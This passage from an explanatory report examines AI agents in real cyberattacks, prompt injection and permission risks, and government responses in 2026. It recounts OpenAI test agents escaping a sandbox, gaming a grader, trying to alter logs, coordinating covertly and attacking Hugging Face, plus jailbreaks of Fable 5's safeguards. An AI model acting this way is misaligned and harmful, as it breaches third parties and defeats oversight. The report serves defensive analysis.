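Dream did not name the government, but the Financial Times identified it as Taiwan's. *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) reports that the Ministry of Digital Affairs then confirmed a July attack from overseas. The ministry described it as a hybrid of conventional hacking and AI agents, not as a fully autonomous attack. Press accounts of the ministry's statement contain none of Dream's figures. *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026) reports that Dream declined to share its data with Reuters.

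The two accounts may differ because Dream had the attackers' files while the ministry had its own agencies' records. The files could overstate what the agents did. If the figures come from the agents' own reports, they could contain errors like those Claude made in 2025. SecureWorld reports that the system caught and discarded seven of its own false findings, which suggests it checked its work better than Claude did, but that evidence comes from the same files.

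Neither Dream nor Taiwan has identified the attackers. Outside experts suspected a link to China because internal documents were in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. The script is a clue to who wrote the documents, but it does not show whether the writers worked for a government.

The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry* reports that the security company Hunt.io found hundreds of the attackers' files on a publicly accessible server while the intrusion was still going on. The attackers had set the AI agent, Hermes, to run commands without human approval, and it explored the ministry's network by itself. Hunt.io found evidence that the attackers had already compromised several systems, but no sign that they had taken data out of the network.

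Hunt.io could not determine how the attackers first got in, so it is unclear whether the agent or a person broke in. The company identified the ministry from references to its internal systems in the files. The ministry has not acknowledged the intrusion.

### Small groups with many victims

Trend Micro, a security company, studied leaked conversations between a hacking group and an AI agent that helped it compromise six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. The group stole data in some of these intrusions. This case is better supported than most because Trend Micro matched the details to technical traces in a separate report.

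The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that a criminal used a group of agents to obtain thousands of login details. In November, Acronis' *BOSSAI* described an operator who used 12 agents to target organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services.

Anthropic found that the way of working it had documented in 2025 had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. These are some of the outcomes from its September report:

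- A Russian espionage group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority.
- Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for extortion, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.
- A single French-speaking activist stole about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, including people's political opinions.

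Anthropic concludes that "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The activist's case supports this, but some of the others were already skilled. Anthropic links the Russian group to Midnight Blizzard, an established espionage operation, and one of the students in the Chinese-speaking group had interned at a security company. Anthropic also can't observe what these people would have achieved without Claude, because real incidents, unlike RAND's trial, have no comparison group working without AI.

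The speed at which models work through many systems is easier to document than any increase in their users' skill. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, attackers gathered login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. A defender who reviews security alerts once a day could miss most of an intrusion like that.

### Has anyone carried out a fully autonomous attack?

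In early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues stated that nobody had reported a fully autonomous cyberattack. Anthropic had already published its account of the espionage campaign, but that campaign was not fully autonomous because people had approved each major stage.

The Taiwan case is the strongest candidate since then for a fully automated attack. Kenny Huang, who chairs the Taiwan Network Information Center, told CNN it was believed to be the first disclosed attack of this kind on a government. Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep disagreed, telling Reuters, "There's still a human in there somewhere," meaning that somebody had to choose the victim and set the objective.

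By that standard, no deliberate attack could be fully autonomous, because someone always has to want it. The nearest thing to an intrusion that no person intended is probably the one at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agent got in without anyone asking it to.

The attacks differed in which decisions people kept for themselves. In the 2025 campaign, people approved exploitation, deeper access and data theft. If Dream is right, the attackers in Taiwan let agents choose their next steps without approval, and the attackers in Thailand did the same for at least part of their operation. But people still direct some operations. *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes an operator who sent instructions to an agent from a phone, even though the agent could run some destructive commands without further approval.

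If Dream's account is accurate and "fully autonomous" means that agents carry out an intrusion without step-by-step approval, Bengio and colleagues' finding is out of date. However, the ministry described the attack as hybrid, which is a good reason not to treat the matter as settled.

### What incident reports miss

These cases come from four main kinds of evidence, each with its own blind spots.

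| Evidence | Example | What it can establish | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's records of its model's use | The 2025 espionage campaign | What people asked the model to do, and what it did | Work done with other models or by hand |
| Files the attackers left exposed | Thailand's finance ministry | Which tools and instructions the attackers used | Whether the agents' reports were true |
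| The attackers' code | The criminals' zero-day | What the exploit does | Who or what found the flaw |
| The victim's records | Taiwan's confirmation | That an intrusion took place | How much of it an agent carried out |

Developers know most about what happens on their own services. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 report that it could see only how Claude was used, but thought the case probably reflected how attackers used other leading models. That is plausible, but Anthropic's own records can't establish it. Developers may also find it hard to spot attackers on their own services. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access keys, so the requests appeared to come from the keys' legitimate owners.

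When attackers run an open-weight model themselves, its developer has no records of how they use it, and outsiders usually find out only if the attackers make a mistake. Researchers discovered both the Thai and the Central Asian operations because the attackers had left a server open to the public. The Central Asian group mostly used DeepSeek's open-weight models. More careful groups could be doing the same thing unnoticed, so the known cases probably overrepresent careless attackers and attackers who use models from companies that look for misuse.

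Victims have reasons to keep quiet, such as embarrassment, legal liability and the wish not to attract more attackers. Thailand's ministry did not respond to questions, and Anthropic and Google did not name most of the victims. Without the victims' records, outsiders often can't check what the intruders took or whether AI affected the outcome.

The selection of published cases also makes the average attack look more advanced than it is. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. Most publishers of these findings sell AI or security products, and a new kind of attack attracts more attention than a routine password theft. The same incident can appear in several reports, as the Mexican case did, so counting reports would overstate the number of attacks.

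Some of these biases hide attacks and others exaggerate them, and nobody has enough data to know which effect is larger. The cases are good evidence that agents now carry out substantial parts of real intrusions, but they are not a basis for estimating what share of cyberattacks involves an agent. Even a rise in reported cases could partly reflect more companies looking for them.

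## How can an AI agent's tools make the agent itself a security risk?

An agent can cause a breach while working for an honest user, either because an outsider hijacks it or because it goes beyond what it was allowed to do. Because it has tools, an agent that misreads a web page can delete files, send messages or run code, rather than just give a bad answer as a chatbot would.

### Instructions hidden in data

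Most software keeps commands apart from data. If somebody types a command into the name box of a payroll form, a well-built program stores it as a name. A language model has no such boundary, because the harness gives it instructions and data as one text. Developers can mark which parts are instructions and train the model to give them priority, which makes the model less likely to follow a planted instruction but doesn't guarantee that it won't.

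Rescorla (2026) explains in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* why such training gives no guarantee. Ordinary software follows rules that programmers write, so its behaviour is mostly predictable. Developers train a model on examples instead, and they can't be sure how it will respond to a new input, even one very similar to those examples. The model may also respond differently to the same input given twice. An attacker can look for wording that exploits this unpredictability. Rescorla concludes that an agent's behaviour becomes untrustworthy whenever it reads anything from a third party, which most useful agents do constantly.

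Filters that look for planted instructions help, but attackers can try repeatedly. If a filter catches 99% of hostile emails and each email is an independent attempt, an attacker who sends 100 has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The model may still ignore the instructions in an email that gets through.

### Permissions and the size of the harm

What a hijacked agent can do depends on its permissions. The agent that repairs a website's login code, for example, might read a file that tells it to send the site's passwords elsewhere. If the agent can read only the code and the tests, it has no passwords to send. If it can read the passwords but has no outside connection, the attacker has to find another way to collect them. If it can read the passwords and has an outside connection, one sentence planted in the file may be enough to make it send them.

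Permissions are central to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), joint guidance on agents from six agencies in five countries. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with the NSA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and agencies from Britain, Canada and New Zealand. CISA (2026) announced the guidance on 1 May.

In one of the agencies' hypothetical examples, a company uses an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To save trouble, the company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and never reviews that access. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. These actions look like a trusted agent's usual work in the company's records, so nobody notices for some time.

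Tools expose an agent to what security specialists call the confused deputy problem, in which somebody with few permissions gets a more privileged program to act for them. The problem is much older than language models, but agents make it worse because they accept requests in ordinary language and can combine their tools in ways nobody planned. Rescorla points out that developers can add a tool just by giving the model a description of it. An agent can therefore gain new powers faster than anyone reviews them.

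The model reads each tool's description. According to the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so a dishonest supplier could attract an agent to a harmful tool by describing it persuasively.

### Agents that review untrusted code

In 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, showed that attackers could turn popular agents from Anthropic and OpenAI against the people using them for defence. They planted instructions in third-party code that a user would ask an agent to check for safety, and these instructions got the agent to run malicious code on the user's own computer. The agents' existing protections did not prevent this.

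The finding matters because searching other people's code for flaws is one of the best defensive uses of AI. Anthropic's models have searched hundreds of open-source projects, and DARPA's competition depended on the same kind of work. This work is inherently risky because a reviewer has to read the code before knowing whether to trust it.

Milanov and Khlaaf's proof of concept shows that an attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed against ordinary users. The danger of a code review also depends on where the agent runs. An agent on a disposable computer with no passwords or network connection would give an attacker much less than one on a programmer's laptop.

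### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. According to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026), Binance says the thieves had spent months getting into its systems, using fake job interviews, a tampered developer tool and its internal AI tools. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that these steps helped them reach the devices of engineers who worked on the exchange's wallets, which hold its cryptocurrency.

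In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, a cyber security expert says the theft exposed the risks of both fake interviews and poorly secured workplace AI. But the AI tools were only one of several steps, so they shouldn't be blamed for the whole loss. Fake recruiters and tampered downloads are familiar methods that might have led to a large theft even without the AI tools.

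The case is also better evidence about permissions than about prompt injection, because an intruder who controls an employee's account can type requests to the company's AI tool and may not need to hide instructions in a document. With either method, a tool that can help someone reach the wallet engineers' devices needs the same protection as the wallets.

Binance replaced 98% of the affected assets within two days. It also rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials (Cabral, 2026, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*).

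### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during an OpenAI test, without being hijacked by an outsider. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, in which models write exploits for known flaws, to measure how dangerous its models could be and decide what safeguards they would need. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) says it reduced the models' tendency to refuse and left off the filters that normally block high-risk cyber work so that it could see their full ability.

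OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists other protections missing from the tests, including the instructions that steer the company's public products away from harm and a second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI also had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not applied it to these tests. The company relied on a sandbox to contain the agents, but they escaped.

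#### What the agents reached

Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI says that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing servers and gained full control of at least one machine. They also obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories.

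Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms that the intruders accessed internal datasets and credentials. The company found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets, and it verified that its published software was clean. This was fortunate because many other organisations download and run this material.

The agents also used four customer accounts on other online services and broke into an application that a customer ran on Modal, a cloud company. Modal says its own platform was unharmed. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data or its products.

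Hundreds of agents were involved, although early accounts described only one. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, to examine the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the two organisations found about 1,200 agents exchanging some 70,000 messages through a channel OpenAI had not provided for that purpose. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

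#### What nobody had asked for

OpenAI had told the agents to break into staged targets. It had not asked them to talk to one another, use the internet or attack another company, and it calls these "dangerous actions that no human directed". But Forlini notes that OpenAI has not published its exact instructions. Outsiders therefore can't check how clearly those instructions set limits.

OpenAI first believed that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. Later investigations found that most of the agents had already obtained the answers by cheating. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic grader worked, so that they could make their answers look legitimate. Some had read that the grader checked how a model reached its answer. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

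Difficulty seems to have encouraged this behaviour. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. Agents that had more time to reason were also more likely to join in. Their persistence, which would be useful on a hard but possible task, led them to try increasingly unacceptable methods.

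Some agents refused to take part and wrote that the activity was unethical. Another stopped because its next step looked unauthorised, then continued after a second agent, which had no authority to give permission, posted a message telling it to go ahead. This failure is similar to prompt injection, since the agent accepted an instruction because it appeared in the text, without checking who had the right to give it. An agent that exceeds its bounds can therefore mislead other agents much as an attacker would.

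#### How far the incident applies to ordinary agents

These models were taking a hacking test with unusually large amounts of computing time and few safeguards, and few office agents work under such conditions. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions, but a company running millions of tasks might still see some failures.

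Agents have also overstepped during mundane work. OpenAI describes one that had to publish a post with a particular time on a practice website, which offered no way to set the time. Although nobody had mentioned hacking, the agent gave itself administrator powers over its computer and changed the time directly, and the training process rewarded it for succeeding. This example is probably more relevant to ordinary businesses than the attack on Hugging Face, because an obstacle in a routine task caused it.

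#### Missed warnings and later changes

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty let the test continue. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the affected system and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruders had taken any of OpenAI's data. OpenAI first found evidence that its own agents were the intruders on 20 July. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

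OpenAI then shut down the research model, paused some training and moved staff to security work. On 26 August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. The company has tightened its sandboxes and restricted internet access. It now requires reasoning monitors whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or in tests. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It is also training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources.

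OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI refined its methods after learning what the agents had done, so the claim is weaker evidence that the monitoring would catch different behavior. The June alert also didn't stop anything, because people misjudged it. The 30-minute rule addresses that problem more directly than a better detector would.

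Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. Its investigators wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models they tried first had safeguards meant to hinder attackers and refused to process the attack data. The attacking agents were running without such safeguards. The refusals delayed the investigators, who then used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own computers.

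### What the standard protections cost

**Least privilege** means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. It limits the harm from both hijacking and overstepping, because the agent can't use a permission it lacks, whether it is following a planted instruction or making a bad decision. However, the agent stops whenever it needs a permission nobody anticipated, and somebody has to keep the permissions up to date. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise checking permissions at each action rather than once at the start, which is safer but adds work and delay.

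**Isolation** separates the agent from systems it does not need, so that a failure doesn't spread. DARPA's call for secure sandboxes applies this principle to agents. An isolated agent may be unable to look up current documentation, install software or work with a colleague's files. OpenAI says its controls before the incident balanced security against researchers' need for some outside material, and that its stricter controls came "at the cost of research velocity".

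**Human approval** can prevent mistakes, but people are slow. The agent that investigated a cloud computer made about 500 tool calls in an hour. At ten seconds per call, the approvals alone would have taken a person 83 minutes. Limiting approval to the riskiest 2% would have reduced this to under two minutes, provided that the harness could identify those ten calls.

When there are too many requests, people also approve them without reading them properly. The AI Now Institute calls this prompt fatigue, and warns that people under time pressure tend to trust automated systems too readily. A second model can review actions faster than a person can. OpenAI checked runs from the incident and found that its reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in them. But a reviewing model also reads text that an attacker may have influenced, so it could share the first model's weakness.

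**Logging** records what an agent did. This lets people detect a problem, trace its cause and undo the damage, but it does not prevent harm. The agencies warn that agents produce huge, repetitive logs in which useful information is hard to find. Hugging Face needed AI to make sense of its own logs, and says this reduced days of work to hours.

A log is useful only if the agent can't change it. The agencies recommend denying agents write access to their logs. In OpenAI's incident, some agents tried to alter the records of their actions to deceive the grader, though OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors used.

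Several protections together are much stronger than one, but only if they fail for different reasons. If two controls each fail once in 100 attacks, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 attacks. If the same flaw defeats both, the second adds almost nothing. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from the incident and is adding controls that do not depend on one another.

The agencies accept that all this makes agents less efficient. In a passage quoted by TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, they advise "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices and standards mature. They say organisations should, for now, use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task is needed at all, since dropping it may be safer than automating it.

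### Is ordinary security practice enough?

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to treat AI security as part of cyber security rather than as a separate discipline. Agents run on ordinary computers and networks, so established principles such as least privilege and layered defences still apply. Organisations already have people and procedures for applying these principles, whereas a separate discipline would need new ones.

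The AI Now Institute argues that models can't distinguish untrusted data from safe instructions, and that the usual protections can't solve this because it is inherent in the models' design. It advises against using agents in cyber defence, national security and critical infrastructure. It also warns against giving untrusted material to any agent that can run code or reach important systems, or whose output people will use to make security decisions.

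The agencies' guidance partly supports this view. They acknowledge that standards for agents are immature, that security tools have gaps, and that rules designed for people do not always work for agents. For now, both the agencies and AI Now would keep agents away from sensitive work. They differ mainly about the future. The agencies expect agents to take on more as practices improve, while AI Now doubts that agents built on current models can ever be suitable for such work.

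Rescorla takes a position between them. He agrees that nobody knows how to secure an agent completely, but considers the technology too powerful to abandon. He recommends assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do.

Limiting the damage a hijacked agent can do works well when the agent doesn't need dangerous permissions, but less well when its job requires them, as with an agent that pays suppliers. Code review falls in between, because a sandbox can stop malicious code from taking over the reviewer's computer but can't stop a hijacked agent from reporting that the code is safe. Somebody has to check that conclusion another way, which uses up part of the time the agent saved.

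The Hugging Face incident gives both sides some support. OpenAI, a leading AI company, failed to contain its own agents, which should worry any organisation with less expertise. But it had not switched on several protections it already had, and its staff let the tests continue after an alert. The incident is therefore strong evidence against relying on a sandbox alone, but much weaker evidence that several well-run controls would have failed.

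Ordinary practice is probably adequate for an agent that sorts public documents and can't send anything out. AI Now's caution is more convincing for an agent with access to a power station's controls or a classified network, because a single failure could do great harm and no current method can rule one out.

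## What have other government bodies warned of, and what has been done about it?

DARPA has written mainly about protecting the AI that the government uses, while other public bodies have paid more attention to attackers who use AI against ordinary organisations. Since June 2026, the US government has begun to intervene in how companies release their most capable models.

### The Five Eyes statement

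The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. On 22 June 2026, its cyber security agencies issued a joint warning to business leaders. The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) lists as signatories the heads of the Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber security centres, the NSA's cybersecurity director, and the acting director of CISA.

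The agencies write that they expect frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and that "The timeline is not years, it is months." They don't make clear what they expect to happen within months. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* interprets the sentence as a forecast that the public will soon have access to advanced hacking abilities. *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years*, an AFP story carried by CBS News, takes it to mean that models will soon outsmart current security knowledge. A forecast this vague is hard to test. The first interpretation has partly come true, since a month later the open-weight Kimi K3 took over AISI's simulated company network in one of ten attempts.

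CyberScoop points out that the agencies do not cite secret sources or methods. They also cite no public evidence, so readers have to rely on the signatories' authority, though the signatories may know things they can't publish.

Their advice does not depend on the forecast being right. They tell organisations to:

- disconnect systems that do not need to be exposed
- install security updates faster
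- deal with old systems that no longer receive updates
- limit who can reach critical systems, and require strong authentication
- rehearse their response to a breach

The agencies admit that "these actions are not new". All five actions would help against the intrusions described so far. The agencies also urge defenders to use AI themselves.

### The evidence behind other warnings

Britain's NCSC, one of the Five Eyes agencies, had given more detail in March. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises its analysis. Over 18 months, the best public models went from almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it, though no public model finished. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best one 18 months earlier, and a full attempt cost about £65. The models did badly at reverse engineering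 (working out how a program operates without its source code), and their attacks were "noisy" and fairly easy to detect.

These figures closely match AISI's results on its company network, which Mythos Preview finished in April. The NCSC was probably describing the same experiments, so its analysis shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

The National Academies rely more on reasoning about how attackers and defenders work. They expect AI to favour attackers in the near term because it can reduce the steps needed to find a flaw, write an exploit or deceive an employee. Defenders' work is harder to speed up, since they have to check alerts, coordinate several teams and change systems that people are using. In the long run, the Academies think defenders could gain a lasting advantage because they can see far more of their own systems than an attacker can. The backlog of unrepaired open-source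 flaws supports the near-term prediction, and Google's work on Chrome makes the long-term one plausible.

GAO concluded in its November assessment that AI extends the reach and impact of familiar kinds of attack. It reviewed published research and agency documents, interviewed specialists and held a multi-day meeting of experts. The assessment is better evidence of what experts believe than of how often such attacks happen.

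GAO and the National Academies both found that there is no widely accepted way to measure how good an AI system is at attack or defence. Yet governments and companies are already making decisions that depend on such measurements.

The bodies broadly agree that AI makes attacks faster and easier, that it can also help defenders, and that better basic security is worth having whatever happens next. Their concerns overlap with DARPA's about defenders' use of AI. GAO's 16 policy options include requiring a person to authorise consequential actions by AI security tools, and keeping a more predictable system ready in case the AI fails. GAO presents these as options for policymakers to consider, not as recommendations.

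### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump had planned to sign an order on AI and security on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The version he signed on 2 June was scaled back, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

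The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets up a process in stages. The NSA uses classified tests of hacking skill to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets the model. Next, the developer and the government choose "trusted partners" to receive early access, so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure before a wider release.

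Secret tests should stay useful for longer than public ones, but outsiders can't check whether they are any good or whether the NSA has set the threshold sensibly.

All of this is voluntary. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licences for developing or releasing them. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray, in *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), nevertheless describe the order as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. Ten days later, the government used a different power to restrict a model that was already on sale.

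### The directive on Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Like the later 5.2 versions, they were one model with different safeguards, and Mythos went only to a small group of organisations working on defence. On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive covering both. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Woodward and Rogoyski describe this as a licence requirement, since Anthropic could apply for permission to supply the models to foreigners.

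Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advises developers to consider whether they now need real-time nationality checks.

The government's letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. It reports that weaker ones, including GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude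 Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

If so, the directive kept very little from attackers. Anthropic was defending its own product, but CyberScoop also reports that older Claude models and open-source Chinese ones could do what the Amazon researchers described. eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* (2026) reports that dozens of security leaders questioned the government's reasoning. The case for the directive is harder to judge because the government explained little of it. The administration said it feared that hostile users could bypass the safeguards. A rule based on nationality is poorly suited to that threat, since an American criminal could use the same bypass.

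The restrictions ended in two stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations, more than 100 including federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, 19 days after the directive.

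The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department lifted the controls after Anthropic promised government testers early access to important new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. However, it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

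Much of the harm fell on defenders. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to its partners specifically for security work, and they lost it for two weeks. When the controls ended, many partners outside the United States were still waiting to get it back. Woodward and Rogoyski add that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. They argue that a country relying on another's models for its cyber defence has a weakness that will grow as the models improve. Among other things, they advise such countries to negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models as a fallback.

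Anthropic objects to the lack of a clear legal process for blocking a dangerous release, and wants one that is transparent and "grounded in technical facts". It does not object to the government having the power to block such a release.

### A voluntary framework that the public cannot read

The testing arrangements developed over the summer. Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed to pre-release government evaluations, according to The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. On 4 August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to settle the framework the June order had called for. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies present agreed to the framework.

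Forlini (2026) reported that day, in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. It was still secret in October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain, whose AISI has published some of the most detailed tests of American models.

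The main objection to voluntary testing is that a company can decline. Conner, however, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The June directive may help explain why, since a developer that refuses testing now knows that the government can make it withdraw the model overnight. That threat may secure cooperation better than the framework's terms do, but it also makes the process less predictable. The think tank CSIS, in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, supports the 30-day review and wants it to be as transparent as possible, so that developers know what to expect.

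Testing before release also misses dangers that arise earlier. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before any such review would have begun. Woodward and Rogoyski likewise argue that regulators concentrate on the terms of public release and neglect how people deploy and contain models. Government testers need enough staff, too. The Next Web describes the US testing body as fragile and notes that its head resigned after only a few months.

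### Capability thresholds

Developers have their own rules about when a model needs stronger safeguards. Most rely on capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do before the company takes further precautions. A company could instead use the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, or an estimate of the risk itself, which is what people care about but is very hard to calculate.

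The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, has compared its members' thresholds for cyber attacks. These are some of them, in simplified form:

| Company | What the model would have to do |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation |
| Anthropic | Greatly improve or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
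| Meta | Carry out a whole attack on a company-sized network that follows best practice, such as installing all updates |
| Microsoft (highest level) | Help a low-skilled person exploit major vulnerabilities, or help experts attack hardened targets in new ways |
| OpenAI (highest level) | Exploit zero-days in many hardened systems, or attack hardened targets in new ways, without human help |

Most thresholds concern either helping people with little expertise or carrying out attacks without human help. OpenAI's threshold refers to "a tool-augmented model", so a company can't show that a model is below the threshold by testing it without tools.

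Because the companies' thresholds differ, a model could cross one and not another. Mythos Preview's discoveries in real software would probably meet Amazon's description, but its takeover of AISI's company network would not meet Meta's, because that network lacked the protections Meta specifies.

The Forum acknowledges that words such as "significant" and "meaningful" leave room for judgement, and that companies do not agree on best practice in security. It also notes that the thresholds mostly concern unskilled attackers, although skilled and well-funded ones may be able to do the most harm.

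A more basic objection is that each company sets its own threshold, tests its own model and interprets the results. Companies under pressure to release a product have a reason to interpret ambiguous results generously. They do not always do so. OpenAI, for example, judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's highest level and delayed parts of the release. Such decisions would be easier to trust if outside testers had access to the same model.

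### A head start for defenders

Staged access lets trusted defenders use a model before other people can. Anthropic's Project Glasswing works this way, and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is similar. Defenders can find and fix flaws in their software while potential attackers are still using weaker models. The June order also asks CISA to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get suitable tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. These organisations would otherwise be unlikely to be among the first partners.

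The head start lasts only until attackers have something comparable. CyberScoop puts open-source models about six to eight months behind the leading companies. That may be long enough for a browser maker that ships updates every two weeks, but it is much too short for health care, where patching usually takes more than a year.

The main objection to limiting access is the existence of open-weight models, which CSIS notes either lack safeguards or have ones that users can easily remove. A US directive also has little control over copies in other countries. The National Academies conclude that limiting access could buy time but is unlikely to be comprehensive or durable, so long-term security will depend more on resilience.

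Foreign developers can also copy some of a restricted model's abilities by distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September the NSA (2026), the FBI and CISA warned that Chinese companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale. A bipartisan bill would have NIST develop guidance on preventing distillation (Johnson, 2026). Distillation requires access to the stronger model's outputs, so limiting a model to a few trusted partners should make it harder. Distillation is a bigger problem for models that companies sell to the public.

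Staged access can still help anyone able to repair software in the few months before attackers have a comparable model. Choosing the partners is harder, because every organisation left out has the same flaws and less warning. Giving more organisations access would protect more software, but it would also create more accounts that thieves could steal.

### Account checks and misuse monitoring

Companies that sell access to a model can check who their customers are and monitor what they do. For Fable 5, Anthropic trained the model to decline dangerous requests, used classifiers to block requests the model might still answer, and searched past activity for patterns of misuse. It also began keeping customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to bypass these defences. Anthropic says some customers disliked this retention.

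Anthropic does not expect to prevent every bypass. It aims to make them narrow or expensive, then detect and stop the people who succeed. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it is drafting a shared scale for their severity, which considers four questions:

1. How much more can the user do than with existing tools?
2. How many kinds of attack does the bypass help with?
3. How much work does it take to turn the result into an attack?
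4. How easily can other people find the technique?

By Anthropic's account, the bypass that led to the June directive would score low on the first question, because weaker models could do the same work. An agreed scale might have helped both sides decide whether the finding justified withdrawing the model. The score would be more credible if someone other than the developer assigned it.

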